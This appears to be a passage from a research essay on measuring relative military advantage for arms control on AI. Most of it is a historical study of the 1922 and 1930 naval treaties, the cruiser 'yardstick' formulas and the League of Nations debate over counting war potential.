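# Measuring relative military advantage in arms control agreements on AI capabilities

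## What must an arms control agreement measure?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states develop, build, deploy or use. Some ban a weapon outright. Others set or preserve a balance between rivals, so the parties need a way to measure each side's strength and check the result. Diplomats and military analysts have worked on this problem for about a century, for warships, armies, air forces and nuclear missiles. It now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), which private companies mostly develop and armed forces use for more and more purposes. Unlike a battleship, which has a size and a location, an AI model is a computer file whose military value depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what other equipment.

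Definitions of arms control differ on how central the military balance is. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, uses the term for any agreement to control the research, production, fielding or use of weapons. A course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium defines it more narrowly as negotiated limits that aim at a stable equilibrium between military powers. The parties to a single agreement may also want different things from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates disarmament, stability and advantage as aims, and argues that successful limitation agreements served more than one of them. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) points out that great powers have often used agreements to lock in a lead. So when a negotiator proposes to count something, the other side has reason to ask which side that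 count would favor.

### Inventory, capability and outcome

People who call one country stronger than another may mean its inventory, which is the weapons, troops and money it has. They may mean its capability, which is what its forces can do, such as how many aircraft can fly tomorrow or how far an army can move in a week. Or they may mean the outcome, which is how a war would end.

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, each have 300 identical tanks. Their inventories are equal, so they would count as equal under a treaty that capped each side at 300 tanks. But Northland maintains its tanks well and has 270 ready to fight, while Southland is short of spare parts and has 180 ready, which puts Northland well ahead on capability. Northland also has a hostile neighbor on its far border, however, and dares not move the 200 ready tanks it keeps there. If the two countries went to war,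 70 Northland tanks would face 180 from Southland, and Southland would probably win, though a mountain range, an ally or a surprise attack could reverse the result again.

Real estimates have the same problem. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) found very few accepted methods for estimating military power. Marshall was then an analyst at RAND, an American research institute, and later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American forces with those of rivals. Marshall wrote that most attempts to measure military power merely tabulate men and weapons. He called this "an evasion of the problem" because a table leaves out what one country's forces could do against another's. RAND's later *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* also treats a country's resources separately from its military capability.

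There is some evidence on how much the choice of measure matters. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, compared gross indicators, such as economic output and military spending, with net ones, which subtract what a state spends to police, protect and serve its own people. Gross indicators exaggerate the power of poor and populous countries. Net indicators better predicted who prevailed in wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. But a measure that is more accurate across many cases can still be wrong about a particular one, and the parties to a treaty care about its accuracy in their own case.

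### Why advantage is relative

Military advantage is one side's better prospect of getting its way in a war or a crisis, and it is always relative to a particular rival. Three hundred tanks are a large force against a neighbor with fifty but a small one against a neighbor with three thousand. If two rivals both double their forces, both spend money and may end up no better placed against each other. Rivals can therefore both gain from a limit that prevents this waste.

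Arms also matter in peacetime. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, arms deter attack, can take territory, and influence how the states settle their other disputes. The states can agree to limit arms, subject to a "war constraint" that neither be left so weak or so dissatisfied that one of them would do better by attacking. Arming also creates a feedback loop, because a state that spends heavily on deterrence benefits less from peace. War then looks less bad to it by comparison, so its rival has to arm more to deter it.

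If a deal would save both sides money, why would either refuse? One answer is that the other side might gain more. Open University's *China and the USA* quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who held in 1979 that even large gains for both parties will not produce cooperation while each fears what the other will do with its added strength. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this into a critique of scholars who thought that international institutions could bring states to cooperate. Grieco's formula for what a deal is worth to a state is

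U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the gap. Suppose that a deal brings one state 10 and its rival 15, and that having no deal is worth 0. With k at 1, the deal is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the state signs. With k at 3 it is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and the state walks away from a gain of 10. The tipping point here is k = 2. Between old allies who face a common enemy k is low. It is high for a state in decline, and for gains that a partner can easily turn into military strength.

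Two replies narrowed the argument. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less as the number of competitors grows, roughly because a state that turns down a deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) disputed where the concern comes from. It argued that states need not have a built-in desire to be ahead, and that their concern about a gap depends on whether their circumstances make it dangerous. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions sidestepped the realist case and that Powell had left out other reasons states might be sensitive to gaps. Snidal answered with a further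 proof that the effect of the number of competitors does not depend on the disputed assumptions.

None of this removes the problem for two dominant rivals bargaining over weapons, because there are only two of them and the gains are military to begin with. Each rival has to be persuaded that W − V is small under the agreement, and somebody has to estimate W and V to do that.

### How much measuring an agreement needs

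Some kinds of agreement require much more measurement than others. Promises about conduct require the least. Péczeli describes a proposal that the United States, Russia and China keep their satellites at least 700 kilometers away from one another's high-altitude satellites, some of which warn of nuclear attack. To check such a promise, a government would track where satellites go, but it would not have to work out whose space forces were stronger.

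A ban needs a definition of what is forbidden and a way to find out whether anyone has it or uses it. Drafters can define a weapon by its purpose instead of its performance. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre found that in wartime states have generally kept complete bans, which are simpler, better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Although a complete ban sets the same limit for everyone, it takes more from the side that relied more on the weapon.

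Equal ceilings require much more. The Council on Foreign Relations calls agreements that cap numbers quantitative and those that ban types of weapon qualitative. To write an equal ceiling, the parties must choose a unit of account, which is what they will count, such as tons of warship, missile launchers or computing operations. They usually also need counting rules, which are conventions that assign a number to an item so that nobody has to examine it each time. For example, a treaty might count every missile of a certain type as carrying three warheads, however many it actually carries. The parties must also accept that equal numbers amount to something like equal strength. Parity is a situation that they agree to treat as equal, whether or not their forces are alike. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists acceptance of strategic parity as one of the foundations of Cold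 War arms control, alongside a bipolar world and a conflict between the two poles. An analysis in War on the Rocks includes the insistence on parity and symmetry among the assumptions that negotiators should now reconsider.

Unequal ratios are the most demanding. They require everything an equal ceiling requires, and the parties must also agree on how unequal to be, as the United States, Britain and Japan did when they accepted a 5:5:3 ratio for their largest warships. Equality is an obvious place to stop bargaining. Without it, a government that accepts a smaller share has to explain at home why it did not get a larger one.

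States can't always rely on bans and promises that require no measurement. On Lamberth and Scharre's reading of the record, arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. States gave up chemical weapons far more readily than nuclear ones because nuclear weapons, though more horrible, are more useful to them. When Washington and Moscow did restrain their nuclear forces, they did so largely through treaties with complicated rules about what each could build. Those treaties had to satisfy only two parties and restricted what states built in peacetime, not what they did in war.

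### What a good unit of account needs

A unit of measurement should first track advantage. When a side's count rises, its prospects against its rival should improve by a roughly corresponding amount. Tanks were a poor unit for comparing Northland and Southland, which had equal numbers of them but unequal prospects.

An agreement must also count something the other side can observe. Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence that a party is keeping an agreement, can rest on inspectors or on a state's own intelligence, which the United States and the Soviet Union used for the SALT treaties of the 1970s. Péczeli judges that counting rules remain useful for warheads and the missiles and aircraft that deliver them, but that many newer technologies offer nothing to count, and that neither on-site inspection nor satellites would help. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*,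 argue that an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also show its rival where to strike. A unit is therefore more useful if inspectors can check it without learning much else.

Inspectors must catch a large breach early enough for the other side to respond, but they do not have to catch every breach. The danger is breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a militarily important violation. Russia has broken several arms control agreements, but an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences argues that American verification and the ability to respond promptly helped keep Russia from gaining a clear military advantage. How much cheating an agreement can tolerate depends on how fast cheating adds to military strength, which differs between units of measurement.

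A good unit is also hard to game. Once a treaty counts something, each party has a reason to put its effort into whatever the treaty leaves out. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it was released from projectiles, so the wording technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. More subtly, a metric can also mislead the people who do the measuring. In a collection on American power, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that rankings and dashboards can give false confidence and draw attention to the metric at the expense of power itself.

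The unit also has to remain useful as technology changes, because treaties run for years. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, did not cover weapons that fly a ballistic path for less than half of their flight. That excluded most hypersonic weapons, which maneuver on the way to their targets, although the treaty did apply to a glider launched on an intercontinental missile. New START had a procedure for raising new kinds of weapon in a joint commission, so its drafters had foreseen that such weapons would appear, even if they had not foreseen this particular one.

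These requirements conflict, so negotiators have to choose which ones to compromise on. Training, maintenance and leadership strongly affect who wins wars, but they are very hard for outsiders to measure. Ships and launchers are easy to count, but engineers who know the counting rule can design more capable ones that still comply with it.

### The terms used for AI

AI makes it harder to choose what to measure. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and note that a rule against "AI" would be unclear because people disagree about what the word covers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. States do not want to give up valuable civilian uses to limit military ones, and most uses of AI are civilian.

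The possible units of measurement come from how developers make and run AI systems. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, translating or analyzing images, without being built for any one of them. The trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Developers produce the weights by training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is the computing power needed to run the trained model, and it limits how many copies can work at once and how long each can spend on a problem. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw.

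Counting chips and model weights measures what a country has in its inventory. An evaluation measures how capable a model is on a test, but not whether an army that owns the model can use it.

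## How did the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 compare fleets?

Warships suit arms treaties better than most weapons do because they take years to build, they are hard to hide, and in the 1920s even the largest navies had only a few dozen of the biggest ships. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limit those ships by weight. In 1929 American officials tried a more ambitious formula that would express the fighting value of any cruiser as a single number.

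### Stopping at 5:5:3

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build more capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most heavily gunned ships afloat), but they also wanted to save money. Fanning (1994) notes in *Peace and Disarmament* that the navy was the largest item of government spending in both Japan and the United States. In 1921 President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to a conference in Washington.

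American officials first had to decide what to count. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, describes how they consulted the General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy. The assistant secretary asked the Board what a "naval unit" was and how strong the five main navies should be relative to one another. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes asked it for a "yardstick". The Board answered that capital ships were the ultimate measure of naval power and proposed limits of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 tons for Japan.

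Those limits would have let everyone keep building, so Hughes chose a "stop now" plan instead. The three powers would halt construction, scrap many ships and settle at about half the Board's figures. The treaty they signed with France and Italy in February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3. To reach it, the United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

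Hughes based the 5:5:3 ratio on existing fleets, not on an estimate of who would win a war. This avoided most of the argument about what each country deserved. Japan came to the conference with about 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States, so a limit of 60 percent was close to what it already had.

Japan's naval planners still objected, because they wanted 70 percent. They expected to fight the American Pacific fleet first and the Atlantic fleet afterward. Suppose the United States had ten capital ships, with five in each ocean. With seven, Japan would enter the first battle with a 7:5 lead, which the planners thought would leave enough ships for the second. With six, its lead would be only 6:5. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the lower figure because he expected Japan to lose a building race against a much richer country.

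In return, Japan also got an American commitment, in Article XIX of the treaty, not to add bases or fortifications in the Pacific outside Hawaii, Alaska and Panama. Britain and Japan accepted restrictions on their own Pacific bases. The General Board opposed the American commitment because a fleet sent to fight Japan would need places such as Guam and the Philippines for fuel and repairs.

The military value of a ton depended partly on a navy's bases. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, explains that the Board wanted battleships of 35,000 tons partly because it had so few bases in the Pacific. A ship that size could carry enough oil to sail more than 10,000 nautical miles, and enough armor and compartments to stay afloat if it was damaged far from a dockyard. A Japanese battleship fighting near home did not need to devote as much of its weight to fuel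 and protection. So although Japan had only three tons for every five American ones, Article XIX made it the dominant naval power in the western Pacific.

### Standard tons and legend tons

A ship's tonnage could be measured in more than one way. Its displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and so depends on what is on board. According to a ship list on Shipscribe, the U.S. Navy's older "normal displacement" assumed full ammunition but only two-thirds of the fuel and stores. The treaty used standard displacement, the weight of a ship fully equipped for war but without fuel, so fuel did not count against a navy's allowance.

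In 1927 British officials revealed that they had measured their capital ships in "legend" tons, the Admiralty's design figures, instead of standard tons. Braisted puts the true British total at about 604,000 tons. Against the American limit of 525,000 tons, that makes the ratio about 5.75:5:3 instead of the 5:5:3 that the Americans thought they had obtained. The extra 79,000 tons equaled more than two battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. The American delegation later asked to build one new battleship in compensation, but dropped the demand in 1930 to get an agreement on cruisers.

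### Cruisers built to the limit

Cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, scout for the main fleet and protect or attack merchant shipping. Hughes had wanted to limit them in 1922 by the same 5:5:3 ratio, but Britain asked for 450,000 tons for itself, 300,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Japan. The negotiators gave up on a total and let each country build as many cruisers as it liked, provided that no ship exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8-inch caliber (the inner width of the barrel).

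The major navies soon wanted to build cruisers only of the maximum size allowed. By 1927 the British Empire was building thirteen of these "treaty cruisers", Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had started two of the eight that Congress had authorized.

The limit also distorted the ships' design, because designers had to fit big guns and powerful engines into 10,000 tons and saved weight on armor. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, called the result "an artificial type" that broke the rules of good design. American builders used electric welding and aluminum to save weight, and were so afraid of exceeding the limit that several of their cruisers came out nearer 9,000 tons. The Italian navy built ships over the limit. Two cruisers that counted the same under the treaty could therefore differ a good deal in weight, and more in how much damage they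 could survive.

In the summer of 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers as a class. The Americans proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. They wanted all cruisers in one category so they could spend their allowance on large ships with long range. The British had bases around the world and long trade routes to patrol, so they wanted many small cruisers and a strict limit on ships with 8-inch guns. They asked for 70 to 75 cruisers. Admiral Hilary Jones, the U.S. Navy's leading authority on arms limitation, calculated that these would total 600,000 tons.

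The General Board also thought that equal navies would still leave Britain ahead at sea, because Britain had more bases and more merchant ships that it could convert into cruisers. The conference ended in August without an agreement. By February 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorized, and 23 of them were heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns, the type Britain most wanted to limit.

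### The search for a yardstick

The British and American navies had each rejected the other's preferred type of ship, so a limit on total tonnage would favor one of them. At a State Department meeting in February 1929, Jones suggested a formula that would value a light cruiser, with 6-inch guns, as a fraction of a 10,000-ton heavy cruiser. Britain could then have more total tonnage and the United States more heavy cruisers, and both could call the result parity.

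Hugh Gibson, an American ambassador, made the idea public in Geneva on April 22. He told a League of Nations commission that his government would consider a way of estimating "equivalent naval values" from a ship's age, size and guns as well as its tonnage. The new American president, Herbert Hoover, had helped prepare the speech. The next day he told reporters that tonnage did not represent the fighting strength of ships and that countries would never agree on the basis of tonnage alone (Hoover 1929, *The President's News Conference*). The Spectator's *Fresh Hope for Naval Disarmament* described Gibson's speech as the turning point in the commission's work.

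The speech had no agreed formula behind it. Time magazine described Gibson as keeping the "Hoover Formula" in his pocket, but Hoover did not ask the navy to get one from Jones until June. In a telegram of July 11, which the U.S. State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), Secretary of State Henry Stimson proposed a formula based on displacement, guns and age. He thought protection and speed depended on these and needed no separate treatment, and he did not expect "a mathematical nicety". In another telegram later that month, he suggested taking the new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard, so that the two sides would only have to agree on how much to deduct for age and for smaller guns.

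### Two formulas

Jones's formula was

E = D × A × G

where E is the ship's fighting value, D is its displacement in tons, A is a factor for age and G is a factor for guns. A new ship has an A of 1.00 and loses 0.02 a year, so at twenty, the age at which Jones would have scrapped it, A is 0.60. G is 1.00 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns.

The General Board had told the administration in July that it was not practicable to compare the fighting value of one class of ship with that of another. A navy's strength, in its view, was not the sum of its ships' strengths, because each class had different tasks. If the government insisted on a formula, the Board wanted only displacement and age in it, since anything else would cause more disagreement. On August 1 it recommended

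E = D × A, with A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

for comparing cruisers, where n is the ship's age in years and K is a constant, for which the Board supplied a table. The K used below, 972, is an inference. Braisted reports that the Board valued a twenty-year-old cruiser at 50 percent of a new one. At n = 20 the product (n − 2)(n + 7) is 18 × 27 = 486, and A comes to 0.5 only if K is 972.

Take a cruiser of 7,500 tons that is five years old and has 6-inch guns. By Jones's formula A is 0.90, so

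E = 7,500 × 0.90 × 0.96 = 6,480.

By the Board's formula (n − 2)(n + 7) is 3 × 12 = 36, and 36/972 is about 0.037. That makes A about 0.963, and

E = 7,500 × 0.963 ≈ 7,220.

A new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns is worth 10,000 by Jones's formula. It is worth about the same by the Board's, in which A equals exactly 1 at the age of two. So one new heavy cruiser is worth 1.54 of the older light ones according to Jones and 1.39 according to the Board. The gap between the formulas changes as the light cruiser ages:

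| Age of a 7,500-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns | Value by Jones's formula | Value by the Board's formula (K = 972) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6,910 | 7,500 |
| 5 years | 6,480 | 7,220 |
| 10 years | 5,760 | 6,450 |
| 15 years | 5,040 | 5,290 |
| 20 years | 4,320 | 3,750 |

Jones took the same amount off a ship's score for each year of age. The Board took off very little in the early years and much more near retirement, so its formula was harsher on a fleet with many ships close to retirement. Two fleets with equal scores one year could also have unequal scores a few years later, as one side replaced its ships and the other's grew older. The negotiators dealt with this by aiming for parity in 1936, when the Washington treaty was due to expire.

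The gun factor was harder to defend. Jones gave the 6-inch gun a factor of 0.96 because sailors could load it by hand and fire it faster, and because he thought it was as effective as the 8-inch gun at normal battle ranges. According to Price, the 6-inch gun fired nine shots a minute and the 8-inch gun three. A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its caliber, so an 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch one. At those rates, the 6-inch gun would fire a greater total weight of shells per minute.

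But the 8-inch gun had a longer range, so a ship with faster-firing 6-inch guns might never get close enough to use them. In 1928 Rear Admiral Andrew Long of the General Board wrote that a 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would have "zero" chance of victory against one with 8-inch guns. The formula that the Board recommended the following year would have given those two ships the same value. Fanning found that the Board judged the 6-inch gun by an older model, while Admiral William Pratt, who disagreed with the Board, had a newer and faster-firing one in mind.

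Each government also had a reason to rate the other's ships highly. The more highly Britain's many light cruisers were rated, the more tonnage the United States could claim under parity. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, thought one large cruiser was worth two and a half to four and a half small ones, and in one letter he called it "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft". By that estimate, Britain needed many small cruisers to match a few large American ones. He compared the two governments to the fox and the stork in the fable, who invite each other to dinner and serve the food in dishes only the host can eat from.

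The two governments never combined their estimates into a shared scale. Stimson had planned for American, British and Japanese experts each to produce a yardstick and then compare them. Braisted writes that Jones and the Board instead applied their formulas all summer while keeping the values in them secret from the British.

### The meeting of September 11, 1929

Over the summer the British lowered their figure to 50 cruisers, 15 of them heavy, with a total of 339,000 tons. MacDonald offered the United States 18 heavy cruisers, but the General Board wanted more. Japan was part of MacDonald's difficulty. He calculated that 23 American heavy cruisers would entitle Japan to 16, one more than Britain, while 18 would hold Japan to 13 or perhaps 12. An American fleet equal to Britain's by an Anglo-American formula could still upset the balance between Britain and Japan.

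On September 11 Hoover called the Board to the White House. The Board's latest report asked for 21 heavy cruisers, the ten existing *Omaha*-class light cruisers and some new light cruisers, about 315,000 tons in all. It also advised against using any yardstick, but Hoover insisted on one. He had the Board's secretary, Captain R. L. Ghormley, calculate on the spot how many American cruisers would match the fifty British ones.

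Using displacement and age, Ghormley got 21 heavy cruisers, the ten *Omahas* and five new light cruisers. Adding the factor for guns reduced the five new light cruisers to four and a half. Hoover asked whether applying the yardstick correctly to give parity produced 21, 10 and 4, and the officers said it did.

That afternoon the Secretary of the Navy brought the Board a draft telegram in which Stimson had written that the Board accepted those figures "as representing parity". The officers denied this and said they had only confirmed, when Hoover asked, that the formula gave those numbers. After more visits from officials that evening, they agreed to describe 21, 10 and 5 as parity.

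Price's account rests on a memorandum by Ghormley, who worked for the Board. Price found no other record of the meeting. Hoover's version, as Braisted reports it, was that three admirals had confirmed that the figures gave parity under the yardstick. Both versions could be honest, because an officer could agree that the formula gave two fleets the same number without believing that they were equally strong.

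Two days later Hoover told reporters that the disagreement with Britain had narrowed to 30,000 tons out of the roughly 1,200,000 tons of fighting ships in each navy. The United States would use those tons for either three heavy cruisers or four or five light ones. As a compromise, MacDonald had suggested making the three disputed ships 10,000-ton cruisers with 6-inch guns. In a telegram that the State Department published, Stimson told his ambassador in London that the Board had rejected this because it saw no advantage in putting 6-inch guns on ships of that size.

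However, the United States would have lost only 4 percent of 30,000 tons, or 1,200 tons, from the change of guns under Jones's formula, and nothing under the Board's. If the officers had believed either formula, they would have had little reason to refuse.

### The bargain in London

The five naval powers met in London in January 1930. Hoover made Pratt his chief naval adviser instead of someone closer to the Board. Pratt liked light cruisers and thought war with Britain impossible. On February 3, Stimson and other American delegates met MacDonald and his foreign secretary, and according to Fanning, they agreed that a yardstick was impossible.

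The British and Americans then bargained over types of ship. The British would not accept 21 American heavy cruisers but would accept 18, and the Americans voted for 18 the next day. The Americans gave up three heavy cruisers, or 30,000 tons, and in exchange their allowance for new light cruisers rose from 35,000 tons to 70,000. The treaty limited heavy and light cruisers separately, so nobody had to decide how many light cruisers equaled one heavy cruiser.

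Japan got better ratios than 5:3 in cruisers and other smaller warships. An American senator and a Japanese delegate worked out those terms in private, apparently without consulting the American naval staff. Pratt accepted them because he cared more about the ships each country would actually build than about the ratio on paper. He did not expect Congress to pay for enough ships to reach 5:3 by 1936, and Japan would have to stop or sharply cut its cruiser building, which gave the United States time to catch up.

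In Article 1 of the treaty, the parties also agreed not to start building replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, apart from a few that France and Italy were already entitled to (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Hoover said that nine battleships, totaling about 230,000 tons, would be scrapped.

### Camouflage, or a way to start talking

Stimson later recalled that Jones, who may have invented the yardstick, had once dismissed it as camouflage. Considerable evidence supports that view. The Board had settled on 21 heavy cruisers before anyone ran the calculation at the White House. In August 1929 the Australian Press Association's newspaper report *Reduction of Sea Power* predicted that the two sides would reconcile their demands by giving a "low valuation" to cruisers used mainly for policing the seas, which would have meant choosing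 the value to fit the deal. At the London conference, Jones said that the yardstick had only been meant for particular building programs at a particular time.

But the talks did restart around Gibson's proposal for a yardstick, which gave both governments something new to discuss after the failure in Geneva. The British delegate welcomed it because it promised to judge ships by fighting effectiveness. In a July letter that the U.S. State Department published, MacDonald wrote, "We can do little now without the yardstick". Earlier British governments had resisted parity in practice, but the yardstick allowed MacDonald to accept it in principle before anyone had settled what parity would require.

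The yardstick probably helped to open negotiations in the spring and early summer, but there is little sign that it determined their result. Other changes may have mattered more. MacDonald's Labour Party had campaigned for naval limitation to save money, and he did not expect to fight the United States. In *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*, Dawes forwarded a letter in which Gibson reported that MacDonald saw no need to balance the two fleets exactly. Gibson added that the yardstick would be easier to apply if Britain first let the United States have more heavy cruisers. The yardstick was supposed to make such a political concession unnecessary.

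### How the system broke down

The London treaty depended on governments willing to overrule their admirals, which became harder in Japan. Many Japanese officers had resented the 1922 ratios from the start. In March 1929 a Japanese navy committee named the United States and Britain as Japan's main enemies and suggested abandoning the Washington limits. As Japan's conflict with China grew and the Depression deepened, governments lost interest in naval limits. By the mid-1930s Japan and Italy had renounced the treaties.

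The Washington ratios made no allowance for a German fleet because the peace treaty of 1919 had restricted Germany's navy. In 1935 Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger one. France, which bordered Germany, began the battleship *Richelieu* that year, exceeding the 70,000 tons of new battleships it was allowed to build before the Washington treaty expired. When Britain objected, the French government replied that Britain had itself set aside the 1919 restrictions. France began another battleship, the *Jean Bart*, in December 1936, less than three weeks before the treaty expired. A new treaty signed in London in 1936 was meant to continue the limits until 1942, but neither Japan nor Italy joined it, and the remaining powers soon went back to building larger battleships.

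## Should civilian industry count as military strength?

When Gibson proposed the yardstick to a League of Nations commission in April 1929, the commission had already spent three years on a broader version of the same problem. In a long war, a country fights largely with weapons made after the war starts, so its factories and workers may matter more than the arms it owns on the first day. Diplomats used the term "war potential" for civilian capacity that a country could turn to war, such as industry or merchant ships.

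The Council of the League of Nations set up the Preparatory Commission for the Disarmament Conference in December 1925 to prepare for a general treaty on armaments. According to Hansard (1927), the record of British parliamentary debates, the commission first met in May 1926 and referred its technical questions to two committees, one on armed forces and one on economics. France wanted any comparison of armaments to include war potential, while Britain and the United States wanted to compare only peacetime forces.

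### Why France wanted to count factories

In the 1920s France had the world's second-largest army, after the Soviet Union's, while the 1919 peace treaty had cut Germany's to 100,000 men. French planners still thought Germany was the stronger country. *The French Approach to Disarmament Between 1920-1930* (Chirouf, 1988) quotes a 1925 assessment that Germany had a bigger population and considerably larger steel and chemical industries. The planners warned that reducing "visible" armaments would leave France inferior.

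To see why, take Northland and Southland again, with different numbers. Northland has 1,000 tanks and could build 20 a month in wartime, while Southland has 400 but could build 50. Ignoring losses and the time it takes to convert factories, Southland would catch up in

(1,000 − 400) / (50 − 20) = 20 months.

If a treaty cuts Northland to 600 tanks and leaves Southland at 400, Southland catches up in less than seven months. If the treaty sets both at 400, Southland is ahead within a month. The more of its existing tanks Northland gives up, the more the outcome depends on industry.

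Few people disputed that industry contributed to military strength. In 1922 the Assembly of the League of Nations agreed that a state's "full military strength" included its industrial and economic power. But it told its statisticians to cover only peacetime armaments and military spending for the time being, according to the League's *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923).

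In 1926 France's national defense council, dominated by officers and technical experts, wrote a definition of war potential for its delegates. It covered a country's people, materials, money and geography, as well as its "intellectual resources", including the mentality of its population and the education of its young. The council admitted that no treaty could limit population, natural resources or industrial development. It made an exception for the aircraft and chemical industries, which could quickly switch to making weapons, and, with Germany in mind, suggested an international body to stop any one country from monopolizing them.

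To make up for everything else, France wanted other countries to promise to help a victim of aggression. According to the Hawera Star's *Armaments* (1926), the commission appointed a committee in May 1926 to reconcile the British position with the French view that limits should reflect how quickly other states could come to the aid of a country under attack.

### The case against counting them

Viscount Cecil, the British delegate, argued that the inquiry should keep to peacetime standards. Fanning reports that the American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, told his delegates to insist on limiting only arms ready for immediate use and to refuse international inspection. The objection to counting industry and manpower was practical, since nobody knew how to express either as an amount of military strength and no government was likely to accept a limit on them.

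The French council had already conceded much of this. The remaining dispute was partly about how long the next war would last. A peacetime count of forces would be a fair guide to the result if existing forces decided the war within weeks, but it would mislead if the war lasted for years, like the last one. Colonel Edouard Requin, a long-serving French military delegate in Geneva, distinguished war potential from a country's power "at a particular moment in time".

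France also applied its principle selectively. Conscription had given it about five million trained men it could call up, and these reserves were as clearly war potential as German steelworks were. But Joseph Paul-Boncour, the chief French delegate, opposed any direct limit on them, arguing that they were left over from the war and would dwindle over fifteen to seventeen years. Chirouf points out that conscription trained new reservists every year, and concludes that the French military designed its whole approach to shield its own forces from disarmament. The treatment of reserves supports that conclusion, but Germany did have more industry, whatever France's motive for raising the matter.

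In October 1926 a cable in the New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926) reported that the commission had endorsed, over British and American objections, the French view that any limit would have to take account of manpower and industrial resources. The delegates still had no agreed way to quantify them.

### Livestock and ocean currents

Earlier that year, the commission's military committee had tried to define "armaments". TIME reported with amusement that the Dutch members proposed fogs, pigs, sheep, cattle and horses, the French proposed birth rates and farm machinery, and the Swedes added favorable ocean currents. The Germans proposed Georges Clemenceau, France's wartime prime minister, and Ferdinand Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies.

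Some of these suggestions may have been jokes at France's expense, but several had a sensible argument behind them. Horses pulled guns, cattle fed armies, and the number of boys born in 1926 would determine how many conscripts a country had in the mid-1940s. Almost everything would help in a war, so the delegates needed a narrower test to limit the list, such as how quickly a country could put each item to military use.

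According to TIME's *The League of Nations Weasel Words*, they got around the problem by agreeing that "Armaments are armaments" and moving the pigs, fogs and birth rates into a long, separate definition of "potentials of war".

### Liners as cruisers

In Geneva, the American government opposed counting war potential, but its navy relied on the same idea when comparing fleets. The General Board complained that equal fleets would leave Britain ahead, partly because of its merchant ships. Braisted writes that the Board and Admiral Jones credited Britain with a five-to-one lead in large ships that it could convert into cruisers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927) reported that at least forty British liners and other large merchant vessels could carry 6-inch guns. If both figures were right and referred to the same kind of ship, the United States had about eight.

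The military value of armed liners depended on how a treaty limited other ships. A liner with 6-inch guns had little chance against a cruiser with 8-inch guns, but it would be more useful if there were few such cruisers. The U.S. Naval Institute noted that Britain's 1927 plan to limit and eventually eliminate the big cruisers would make its liners potentially more valuable. Braisted suspects that Jones opposed smaller battleships for a similar reason.

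This is the French argument applied to ships, since a tighter limit on warships makes the civilian ships it doesn't cover more important. Yet the yardstick formulas that Jones and the Board produced two years later had no term for merchant ships.

### Money as the common unit

Limiting military spending seemed to avoid these difficulties. Governments already recorded their spending, and a single sum could cover soldiers, ships, tanks and aircraft. Supporters on the Preparatory Commission also thought that the public would easily understand a spending limit and that it would relieve strained treasuries.

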